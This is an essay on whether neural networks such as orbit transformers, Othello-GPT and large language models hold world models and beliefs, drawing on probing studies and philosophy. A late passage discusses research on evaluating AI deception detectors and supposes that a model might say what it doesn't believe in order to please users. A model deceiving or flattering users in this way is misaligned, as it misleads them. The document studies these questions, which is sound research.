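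Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The formulas don't support that strong a conclusion. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned model and the same test set, so the search may have found no short formula that fitted well and returned a different bad one each time. The failure to recover Newton's law is much better evidence than the variety of the replacements.

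They tried a smaller version with three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions from an orbit and the size of the force at 10 of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of their estimates for the other points were poor. The models had certainly read about gravity in training, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. All three are well behind today's best models.

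Fine-tuning might itself have damaged the learned structure that the test was meant to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network's weights unchanged and used a linear probe to read the force. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions. After full fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions correlated at only 0.05. Fine-tuning also reduced the information about speed and distance in the network's activations. Internò and colleagues attribute this partly to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

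Narrow data can't be the full explanation, because the systems that Vafa and colleagues used in their search for a law had stars of different masses. The raw positions are a weak baseline, since a weighted sum of coordinates can't express an inverse-square law. Still, a correlation of 0.91 makes it likely that the original network contained something close to the force. It is unclear why fine-tuning didn't use it. Training a new output can distort useful features before the network learns to rely on them, so a failed test of this kind may reflect the fine-tuning method as well as the model.

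### Othello boards and legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied the inductive bias probe to Othello. Their pretrained transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. But its R-IB was almost the same as that of the same network fine-tuned from random weights (0.70 against 0.71), and its D-IB was lower (0.62 against 0.84). This is surprising if training on Othello teaches a network to represent the board.

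The researchers suggest that the network groups boards by their legal next moves. For pairs of different boards, D-IB was 0.63 when the legal next moves differed and 0.46 when they were the same. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned networks to write out the whole board. The networks' boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right moves. This pattern would appear if a network learned only as much about the board as it needed for the next move. That explanation would also fit the local rules that other researchers found in Othello-GPT.

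The difference in D-IB may have another explanation. Boards that allow the same moves probably tend to look alike, and a network that records each square separately would naturally give similar answers for similar boards. Doing so is sensible when learning from 100 examples, but it lowers D-IB when the labels are random. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare pairs of boards that differ by the same number of discs.

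More natural tasks give a better impression of what the network can reuse. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to judge who had more discs on the board, whether Black had more in the top or bottom half, and who had more along the edges. The table shows the transformer's accuracy:

| New task | From random weights | After training on Othello moves |
|---|---|---|
| Who has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
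| Which half has more black discs | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Who has more discs on the edges | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Learning to predict moves helped with all three tasks. Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better inductive bias scores did better on these tasks, but they report only the size of the correlation, not its sign. I combined their published scores for ten networks using their own ratio, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and it correlates negatively with accuracy on all three tasks, from about −0.5 to −0.96. One untrained network strongly affects these correlations, but they remain negative without it. So in Othello, the networks that scored better on the inductive bias probe tended to do worse on new tasks about the board. This seriously weakens the case for using a low score as evidence that a network can't reuse what it has learned.

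### What made a transformer represent forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked why the orbit model had failed to represent forces. They identified three features of its training and changed each one.

The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. The token vectors started out random, so the model had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It never learned this very well. A linear probe could recover a coordinate from its token's vector with an *R*² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clumps. Liu and colleagues therefore gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

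When a network predicts a long orbit, it has to use its own earlier predictions as input, and small errors can build up until the predicted planet falls into the star or flies away. The researchers reduced this problem by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs.

The last change was to limit how far back the network could look. Over short intervals, Newton's laws need only the last two positions to determine the next one. Liu and colleagues compared networks that could use two positions with networks that could use 100, and trained linear probes to read the force and the shape of the orbit. The table gives the approximate *R*² of the best probes:

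| Positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given a long history of positions, a network can work out which ellipse the planet is following and continue the curve, much as Kepler did. If it sees only two positions, it has to work out how the planet's motion is changing, which is closer to Newton's approach. The networks with longer histories also made more accurate long-range predictions. So training may have done little to make the earlier model rely on forces, because it rewarded accurate positions and the model could predict those well by continuing the curve.

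The figure of 0.999 is less impressive than it looks. Over a short interval Δ*t*, a planet's acceleration is approximately

(*r*ₜ₊₁ − 2*r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₋₁) / Δ*t*²,

where *r*ₜ is its position at step *t*. This is a weighted sum of the next position and the last two. If a network's activations contain its two inputs and an accurate prediction, a linear probe can get an approximate force from them, even if the network never computed the force as a separate quantity. The mass of the star was also the same in every orbit, so these networks couldn't have learned how force depends on it. Liu and colleagues didn't edit the representations or test the networks on new tasks. Their results help explain why a network might not represent forces well, but don't establish that a network which does represent them can put them to other uses.

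In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned orbit models on a new task, predicting forces, with 25 labelled points from each of 16 orbits. They scored the predicted force directions by cosine similarity to the true ones. A model trained in the ordinary way averaged 0.337. Another model, which used positions relative to the star and had also learned to predict how its own representation of each planet would change, averaged 0.544. When the researchers doubled the star's mass without further fine-tuning, the averages fell to 0.271 and 0.413.

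Changes to training can therefore improve transfer, though this result comes from a single pretraining run. The better score is still low for such an easy question. Gravity always pulls the planet towards the star, so a model that has the planet's position relative to the star only needs to reverse its direction to find the direction of the pull.

### Maps described in a prompt

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which makes it hard to tell what the model could already do. Researchers can avoid this by putting the new task in a prompt.

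Suppose each square of a four-by-four grid is assigned a word, and a prompt lists the words someone passes while wandering from square to square. Earlier work found that language models' activations come to reflect the grid's layout, with the activations for neighbouring squares' words moving closer together. Lepori and colleagues tested whether four open models could use this map. After the walk, they gave examples of a rule, such as moving two squares in a certain direction, and asked the models to apply it to a new word. The models got at most about 40% right on the four-by-four grid, but some scored above 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates. So they could often learn the rule, but struggled to apply it to a map they had inferred from a walk.

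Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found that models did better after seeing demonstrations of the whole task. Their prompts used walks of 48 to 80 steps on grids whose squares were labelled with names of fruit. Before the question, they added up to 32 demonstrations, each with its own walk, examples of the two-step rule and an answer. Each demonstration assigned the fruits to squares differently, so copying an earlier answer wouldn't work. They tested nine models, ranging from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-6.1-Terra, on five kinds of grid, with 300 questions for each condition.

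Worked examples improved accuracy across the models, and GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% with 32 of them. But some of this improvement didn't depend on a map of the grid. In the four-by-four grid, the question and its examples of the rule eliminate 13 of the 16 fruits, so a model that learned to exclude those could get a third of the answers right by guessing among the three that remain. Matsutani and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the walk in the question, which destroys the information about the grid. The Qwen3 models were nearly as accurate as before, but the three commercial models did clearly worse, so those three must have been using the walk.

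Linear probes could decode the grid from the Qwen3 models' activations equally well with and without worked examples in the prompt. But the examples changed which directions in the activations encoded the grid, and probes trained on prompts with examples failed on prompts without them.

To test whether the models used the map, Matsutani and colleagues erased the directions that carried it and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. As a control, they made equally large changes in random directions. Here are the typical falls for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the four-by-four grid:

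| What the researchers erased | No worked examples | 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| The map | 11% | 10% |
| Random directions | 20% | 5% |

Without worked examples, erasing the map did less harm than the control, but with them it did about twice as much as the control. In repeats with three Qwen3 models on all five grids, worked examples increased the effect of erasing the map relative to the control in all 15 cases, and 12 of the increases were statistically significant. The increases ranged from 0.007 to 0.28 in log probability.

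Worked examples made erasing the map more harmful in only eight of the 15 cases, although this would be expected if the models had started using it. The control did less harm in all 15, so much of the measured effect comes from the models becoming more resistant to random damage. With 16 examples, erasing the map did more harm than the control in nine cases, compared with one case without examples. This is modest evidence that worked examples bring the map into use to some extent. It also comes from models that could do almost as well without a meaningful walk, while the commercial models that clearly used the walk weren't open to inspection.

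### Absent, unused or tied to one task

A model might fail at a new task because it lacks the relevant representation. This is probably true of the taxi models trained on shortest routes, since probes and edits found little sign of a street map in them. On any theory of belief, these models have very little that could count as a belief about which streets exist.

A model might instead hold a representation without using it. This seems true of the orbit model's information about force, and of the grid when the prompt has no worked examples. Like tree rings, such information is useful only to an observer. But worked examples may lead the model to use a map without any change to its weights, so a representation that is unused on one prompt may still be usable. A dispositionalist could compare the model to a person who needs a hint to remember something they know. The comparison is weaker if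 the model needs so many examples that it is effectively learning the task from scratch.

A representation might also be used for only one task. Experiments that edit Othello-GPT's record of the board show that it uses the record to choose legal moves, and the tests with similar networks suggest that learning to predict moves helps with other questions about the board. Those tests don't establish that the answers depend on the same record, because pretraining could have supplied other useful features. To find out, researchers could train Othello-GPT to say which player has more discs while preserving its ability to predict moves. They could then choose a position where one disc decides the answer and change that disc in the network's record. If both the answer and the predicted moves changed correctly, the network would be using the same record for both tasks. If only the moves changed, the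 record would look more like a step in choosing moves.

Training on several tasks from the beginning might encourage this kind of sharing. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained networks on seven geometric tasks about the locations of 5,075 cities. Training on several tasks at once led networks to develop similar maps, even when the networks had no tasks in common. But some tasks made it harder for the networks to add new cities to their maps during fine-tuning. A shared map of the old cities therefore didn't guarantee that a network could use what it learned about a new city.

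## Whether the tracked state is the model's own belief

Even if Othello-GPT's record of the disc on E6 passed every test proposed so far, many philosophers would hesitate to say that the network believes the disc is black. Passing would mean that the record is accurate, that editing it changes the predicted moves as the rules require, and that the network can also use it to identify which player has more discs. Philosophers might still object that the network learned only to predict moves, that it has never encountered a board, or that it has no desires. Language models raise two further doubts: they also represent what other people believe, and a change of wording can change what they seem to believe themselves.

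### Trained only to predict

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model has no real knowledge, because all it ultimately does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein quote this remark and reply, using the evolution argument described earlier, that a goal doesn't determine the means of reaching it. Othello-GPT shows that they are right. It was trained only to predict moves, and it learned to do so by keeping a record of the discs.

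Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this kind of inference the "redescription fallacy". They argue that it ignores the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, which rewards things other than prediction, such as helpfulness. They also object that it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Goldstein and Levinstein add that the same argument would apply to people, who also learn a great deal by picking up statistical patterns.

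A better version of the objection concerns what internal states are for. Suppose a cell in a frog's brain fires when a fly goes past, and occasionally when a bee does. If the cell represented whatever made it fire, it would represent "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. Many philosophers say it can be wrong about the bee because evolution preserved such cells for helping frogs catch flies. Training preserves a language model's internal states for helping to predict tokens, so perhaps their function is only to track which words come next. In that case, they could be wrong about words but not about the world. Millière and Buckner, citing the philosopher Patrick Butlin, agree that next-token prediction looks like the wrong kind of objective to give a state the function of tracking the world.

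Goldstein and Levinstein compare training to natural selection. They see no reason why it should matter that evolution works on random mutations while training adjusts weights in whatever direction lowers the loss. If a state lowers the loss by tracking discs, training selected it for tracking discs. Similarly, the frog's cell survived because it helped frogs reproduce, but philosophers don't usually conclude that it represents reproduction.

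According to Millière and Buckner, Mollo and Millière look instead to the later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers. Raters prefer factually accurate answers, so this stage can select states because they track facts. If so, a model wouldn't need a camera or a robot body to represent the world, and having one wouldn't be enough. A weakness of this proposal is that raters can reward only what seems accurate to them, so a state that tracked what they would accept might do as well as one that tracked the truth, or better.

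The simple version of the objection fails, but it is still unclear what any given state has the function of tracking. In Othello, the legality of a move depends on the actual discs, so a false record of the board leads to bad predictions. In ordinary text, what people write depends on what they think. A model trained on medieval astronomy would predict the text better by tracking what the writers thought about the Sun than by tracking where the Sun is. Training on text therefore allows states that track the truth, but researchers have to find out case by case whether a model has them.

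### What an Othello model's board refers to

Bender and Koller's objection is about contact with the world. A person who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary would go from one unknown symbol to another without learning what any of them stands for. Othello-GPT is in a similar position, since it receives 60 kinds of token and nothing in the token for E6 resembles a square. When Chawla and colleagues scrambled which token stood for which square, their network learned the same board in a rotated form.

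One reply appeals to how names work. Someone who has picked up a physicist's name can use it to refer to that physicist even if all their beliefs about the person are false. Saul Kripke explained this by a chain of use that runs from the original naming, through other speakers, to the present speaker. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a language model's words could refer in the same way, as long as the model counts as part of a linguistic community with the right chains.

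Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Millière and Buckner describe two ways around this. Koch argues that a model's design substitutes for the intention, because it makes the model continue the usage in its training text. Pepp argues that passing on a name never required an intention, since mechanical repetition is enough. But models can also invent names, for instance for parts of a picture they have just made out of typed characters. These names have no earlier use to continue or repeat, so it matters again whether a model can have intentions.

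Even if this reply succeeds, it does little to show that a model has beliefs, because it is about the model's words and not its internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a person who speaks no French but sounds out French sentences. Whether those sentences mean anything when that person says them is a different question from whether the person has beliefs. Similarly, a system could produce words that refer to Laos without believing anything about Laos.

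*Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although nobody can point to what they stand for. Text is full of evidence about how concepts are connected, so a model could learn their roles without any other contact with the world. This reply does apply to internal states. Othello-GPT's record of E6, for example, has such a role because it combines with the records of other squares to determine which moves are legal.

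However, roles don't always settle what a state is about. If we rotate an Othello board by 180 degrees, the starting position and the rules stay the same, so the corner squares A1 and H8 have identical roles. Role alone therefore can't make one record about A1 and the other about H8. Goldstein and Levinstein point out more generally that different sets of things can share one structure, so something outside the structure has to determine which set the states represent. In Othello-GPT the tokens do this, because the record of A1 changes from "empty" when the token for A1 arrives. Another difficulty is that Ned Block's version of the theory, on which Piantadosi and Hill draw, included links to perception and behaviour, and a text-only model has neither in any ordinary sense.

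*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) builds this outside connection into its definition. On its account, a system understands some property of a target if it meets four conditions:

- it contains an adequate model of part of the target;
- this model tracks the property without memorising examples;
- stable "bridge principles" connect the model to the target;
- the system can use the model to derive claims about the property.

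The study concludes that Othello-GPT understands the state of the board in this sense. The bridge principles are the convention that each token stands for a move on a particular square and the rules that turn a list of moves into a position. Probes play no part, because researchers add them afterwards and the network runs without them.

The network also runs without anyone knowing which square a token stands for, which is awkward for the account in *A Model of Understanding*. On that account, bridge principles belong to the system only if they are fixed in advance, run automatically and contribute to what the system can do. People use the convention that matches tokens to squares when they prepare the training games or read the predictions, so the paper counts the encoding and decoding of tokens as part of the system. That is a reasonable way to define understanding, but it makes the link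 to the squares depend partly on the people around the network.

In the version trained on random games, the record of E6 is most plausibly about the position in the game, in the sense that two people playing by post share a position even if their boards are different sizes. It can't be about a physical disc, because a computer program generated those games without a board or discs. Wooden discs, numbers in a program and a list of moves can all determine the same position. People, too, know a position only through pieces or symbols like these, so the network's lack of contact with a board is a much weaker objection here than it would be for cats or coconuts.

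The record includes discs whose colour makes no difference to the next move but may matter ten moves later. This counts against the sceptical view that the record is only about which tokens may follow. If the record tracks everything that could affect the rest of the game, saying that it is about the position differs little from saying that it is about all the possible continuations.

Cats exist apart from any notation, and for them Goldstein and Levinstein rely on a longer causal chain, in which cats cause people to write about cats and that writing shapes the model's internal states. They also point out that a state can represent something that doesn't cause it. For example, a barometer reading represents a coming storm because falling pressure causes both. They suggest that a capable enough text predictor could form hypotheses about what produced its text, as scientists do about things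 too small to see.

Goldstein and Levinstein cite as evidence the small transformers that represented the hidden states of an artificial process. This supports their case less than it seems to, because many different processes can produce the same sequence. They argue more convincingly that the objection is fragile, because even if it worked against text-only models, it would not apply to models that use the same architecture and also process images.

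### A system that wants nothing

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire in terms of each other. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief were true. On this definition, a system without desires can't have beliefs, however good its internal records are.

Othello-GPT seems to fit that description. It produces a score for each of 60 tokens, and something else has to choose a move. Nothing in the training of the version that learned from random games favored winning over losing. Millière and Buckner also note that there is no evidence that Othello-GPT uses its board to play out several lines and compare them. They consider its board a clear case of a world model in a minimal sense, but leave open whether it meets the stricter standard of supporting planning.

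A defender could reply that a belief only has to be able to serve a goal when there is one. Suppose engineers connected Othello-GPT to a program whose goal was to finish with the most discs, and which consulted the network's record of the board before each move. The record would then do what a player's beliefs do. This shows that the record could serve as a belief, but the beliefs would belong to the network and the program together. For the network alone, I think the lack of desires is the most damaging of these objections, unless one thinks that representing something as true is enough for belief.

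The case is different for large language models. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the worry that producing text is not really acting, and reply that a person who only ever typed could still have beliefs and desires. They also discuss experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more as the proposer if it had previously played the responder. This is suggestive at best, because earlier text in a prompt can shift a model's output for many reasons.

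Coding agents provide much better evidence. They break a large task into parts, write code across many files, run tests and change their plan when something fails. An interpretationist could naturally describe such an agent as believing that a function is broken, wanting to meet the user's specification and intending to fix the function first.

Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution:

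- The user sets the agent's goals.
- Each session starts without memories of earlier ones.
- The agent's behaviour may come from a patchwork of tendencies, produced by different stages of training and by the prompt, without any clear order among its goals.

The source of an agent's goals doesn't seem to matter much, since employees also pursue goals that someone else has set. An agent without memory could still have beliefs, though they would be short-lived. It is a more serious problem if an agent has no reasonably consistent goals, because many different combinations of beliefs and desires will then fit its behaviour equally well.

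As Millière and Buckner describe it, Butlin's work on agency sets one standard for being an agent and another for having desires. A system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs for their value in reaching a goal over several steps. To have desires, it must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Many systems built on language models arguably meet the first standard, but most fall short of the second. Belief may require only the first, since an agent that tracks which tests have failed and uses this to decide what to do next already has a role that beliefs could fill.

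In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that much less is needed. They start from the fact that people literally say that language models answer questions. They argue that only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question, so anyone justified in saying that a model answers is also justified in ascribing beliefs and intentions to it. Everyday speech is weak support for this, since people also say that a satnav thinks they are on the wrong road. Besides, a language model can answer questions as itself, as Sherlock Holmes or as a flat-earther, and these answers can't all express its own beliefs.

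### Whose belief it is

Much of the text a language model processes is about what people think. To continue a story, the model may need to keep track of what each character believes, including when that belief is false.

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2025) explains how Llama-3-70B-Instruct tracks characters' beliefs in very simple stories. In each story, two characters each change the contents of a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The researchers then ask the model what one of the characters believes is in one of the containers. Bob knows what is in the bottle, but he knows what is in the cup only if the story says he can see what Carla is doing.

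They found that the model answers in several steps:

1. It gives each character, container and drink an internal tag that records its order in the story, such as "first character" or "second container".
2. At the word "beer", it stores the tags for Bob and the bottle together, which links them to that drink.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, attention heads look back for the place where those two tags occur together, and retrieve the tag for the drink.
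4. The model uses this tag to look back again and fetch the word "beer".
5. If the story says that Bob can see Carla, the model makes another tag for this relation. It uses the tag to retrieve information about Carla and update what it treats Bob as believing.

Prakash and colleagues tested this account by moving parts of the activations from one story to another and checking whether the answers changed as predicted. The answers did change that way, so the information about Bob's beliefs affects the output, as the record of the board does in Othello-GPT.

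The tracked state is information about what Bob believes. In a story where Bob wrongly thinks that a cup of coffee contains beer, the model has to represent both what Bob thinks is in the cup and what is actually there. If everything the model represented were its own belief, it would believe both that the cup contains beer and that it contains coffee. The model might itself believe that Bob thinks the cup contains beer, which would be correct even though Bob is wrong. And since Bob is fictional, the model need not believe that he exists.

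This is a problem for any attempt to establish belief by decoding a state and editing it. A record of Bob's false belief can accurately represent what Bob thinks, work the same way across many stories and control the model's answers without being the model's own belief. Researchers therefore also have to show how the model uses the record. They could change the record of what Bob thinks is in the cup, then ask the model what Bob thinks is in the cup, what is actually in it, and whether a reader who dislikes coffee should drink from it. If only the first answer changed, the edit would have changed only what the model attributes to Bob. If all three changed, it would have changed what the model treats as true in the story. Neither result would show what the model takes to be true in the real world. A general marker of truth inside the model might show that, but the evidence for such a marker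 comes mostly from short, simple sentences.

Role-play makes it even harder to tell whether a tracked state is the model's own belief, because the model then speaks as a character. To test a lie detector for AI systems, researchers need examples of a model saying something it doesn't believe, and they often get them by putting the model in a fictional scenario that encourages deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that it is unclear whether a model in such a scenario is trying to create a false belief or just following an instruction to play a part, as an actor does without lying to the audience.

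Smith and colleagues also argue that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts itself across two conversations might be honest in both. They suggest varying the situation to distinguish such cases from dishonesty, as one could with a dog that whines at the door and then goes out to play. If the dog has only learned that whining opens the door, it may keep whining at a sceptical owner. If it is trying to make the owner believe something, it should respond to the owner's doubts. They accept that such tests will be difficult with language models, and that in the worst case there may be no definite answer about what a current model believes.

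Othello-GPT avoids most of these complications because it represents one board at a time and never has to continue a misremembered game. But it therefore doesn't need to distinguish between accepting that E6 is black and merely representing it as black. People who think belief requires this distinction will say that the network's board is too simple to be a belief. Others will disagree, comparing the network to an animal that relies on its only map of its surroundings.

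### Whether apparent beliefs are stable

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs. If a slight change in a question produces very different behaviour, an interpretationist will find no consistent pattern to explain. A representationalist has a problem too, because a state that guides behaviour under one wording but not another doesn't play the role of a belief very well.

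They offer two possible explanations of why a model with beliefs might contradict itself. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that an instance playing chess needn't agree with an instance writing poetry. Or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say what it doesn't believe. The second explanation needs independent support, because otherwise it could explain away any inconsistency. The work of Smith and colleagues suggests a third explanation, that the prompt changed the belief.

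Smolin and Wilder (September 2026) tested how much instability there really is. As described earlier, they inferred one degree of belief from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others, across 16 prompts in each of three settings. Many of the prompts presented the same decision in different ways. A model might have to:

- act if the probability of kidney disease is above one third;
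- act on the basis that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm;
- take a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not.

Anyone whose only aim is to maximise the expected result should act at the same point in all three. With probability *p*, for example, the bet has an expected value of 2*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above one third.

For each decision, Smolin and Wilder assumed that the probability of acting depends on the degree of belief *z* as

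logit Pr(act) = α + β logit(*z*),

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and α and β are numbers fitted to the model's answers. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(*z*) = −α/β. If β is 4 and α is 2.77, this happens at *z* = 1/3. The model would then act about 6% of the time at *z* = 0.2 and 94% of the time at *z* = 0.5. A larger β makes the switch sharper.

For the most capable models, the predictions had a concordance (the share of cases in the right order) of 0.8 to 0.95 and explained about 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. Both figures were much lower for weaker models. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the predictions remained accurate on a way of presenting the decision, or a whole setting, that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the formula.

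The weaker models' inconsistencies also followed a pattern. These models often needed a higher degree of belief to take a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in other terms, as a cautious person might. The effect was largely absent in the strongest model. In the best models, asking directly for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Millière and Buckner report an earlier argument by Keeling and Street that every main way of measuring a language model's confidence is unreliable. For capable models and questions like these, the new results are substantial evidence against that claim.

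These results make it hard to argue that the best models are generally unstable. But the prompts varied the question, not the model's role. Nobody asked the model to play a character, gave it a misleading story or pressed it to change its mind. In those situations it is most doubtful that the tracked state is the model's own belief.

The study also doesn't identify an internal state, because Smolin and Wilder inferred the degree of belief from outputs alone. The model gave its 16 answers in separate runs, so no single pattern of activity lasted through all of them, though the runs used the same weights and the same description of the case. A short program that calculated a patient's risk from a medical formula and compared it with the threshold in each question would also score very well, so a high score is compatible with very different internal workings.

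Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence by decoding a probability of kidney disease from the model's activations, checking whether it matches the one inferred from behaviour, and then raising it in each run. If the model then reported a higher probability, accepted more bets and recommended more tests, all by the predicted amounts, the decoded state would explain its coherent behaviour. If only the reported probability changed, the decoded state would be involved in how the model reports a number but not in how it decides.

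Smolin and Wilder also tested whether it is better to attribute beliefs to a model or to a single conversation. They had Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 write five separate passages of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which passage came before. Answers given after one passage helped predict those given after another, but usually less well than answers given after the same passage. These results partly support the idea that each conversation has its own beliefs, although conversations with the same model also have much in common.

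The philosopher Grace Helton argues that people have a belief only if they can revise it in response to strong evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein consider what this means for language models, whose weights stay fixed after training. New evidence in a conversation can change a model's activations, so its temporary states could be beliefs by this standard, but the information in its weights could not. The temporary record that Alice lives in Laos could therefore qualify, but not the lasting map that shows where Laos is, which reverses the usual comparison with human belief.

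That seems too strict. Some people with severe amnesia can accept a correction and have completely forgotten it an hour later. They go back to what they thought before, and we still say they believe it.
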